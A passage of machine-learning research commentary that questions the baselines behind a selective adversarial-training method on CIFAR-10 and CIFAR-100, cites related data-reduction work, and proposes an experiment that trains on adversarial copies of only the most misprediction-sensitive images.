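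But the baselines look weak. Networks like these usually reach well over 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% here. Surprisingly, attacking a fifth of the images also produced a more robust network than attacking all of them.

AGAT may lead on CIFAR-10 because the baseline, adversarial training on all images, trained for fewer passes there than on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of training images at the same size, and AGAT took about 16 minutes on each, but the baseline took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100. Fewer passes wouldn't explain AGAT's lead on CIFAR-100.

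Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, also concentrate on images near the decision boundary, which they choose from the extra unlabeled data that some adversarial training methods use. Their networks were nearly as robust with a fifth to a tenth of that data.

None of these methods ranks images by misprediction score. A direct test could use the existing ranking of CIFAR-10's training images and train one network with REVa's adversarial copies of only the most sensitive fifth. A second network would train with the same number of adversarial copies of randomly chosen images. Some sensitive images may have wrong labels, so the tester should check those labels first, because the extra training could reinforce the mistakes.
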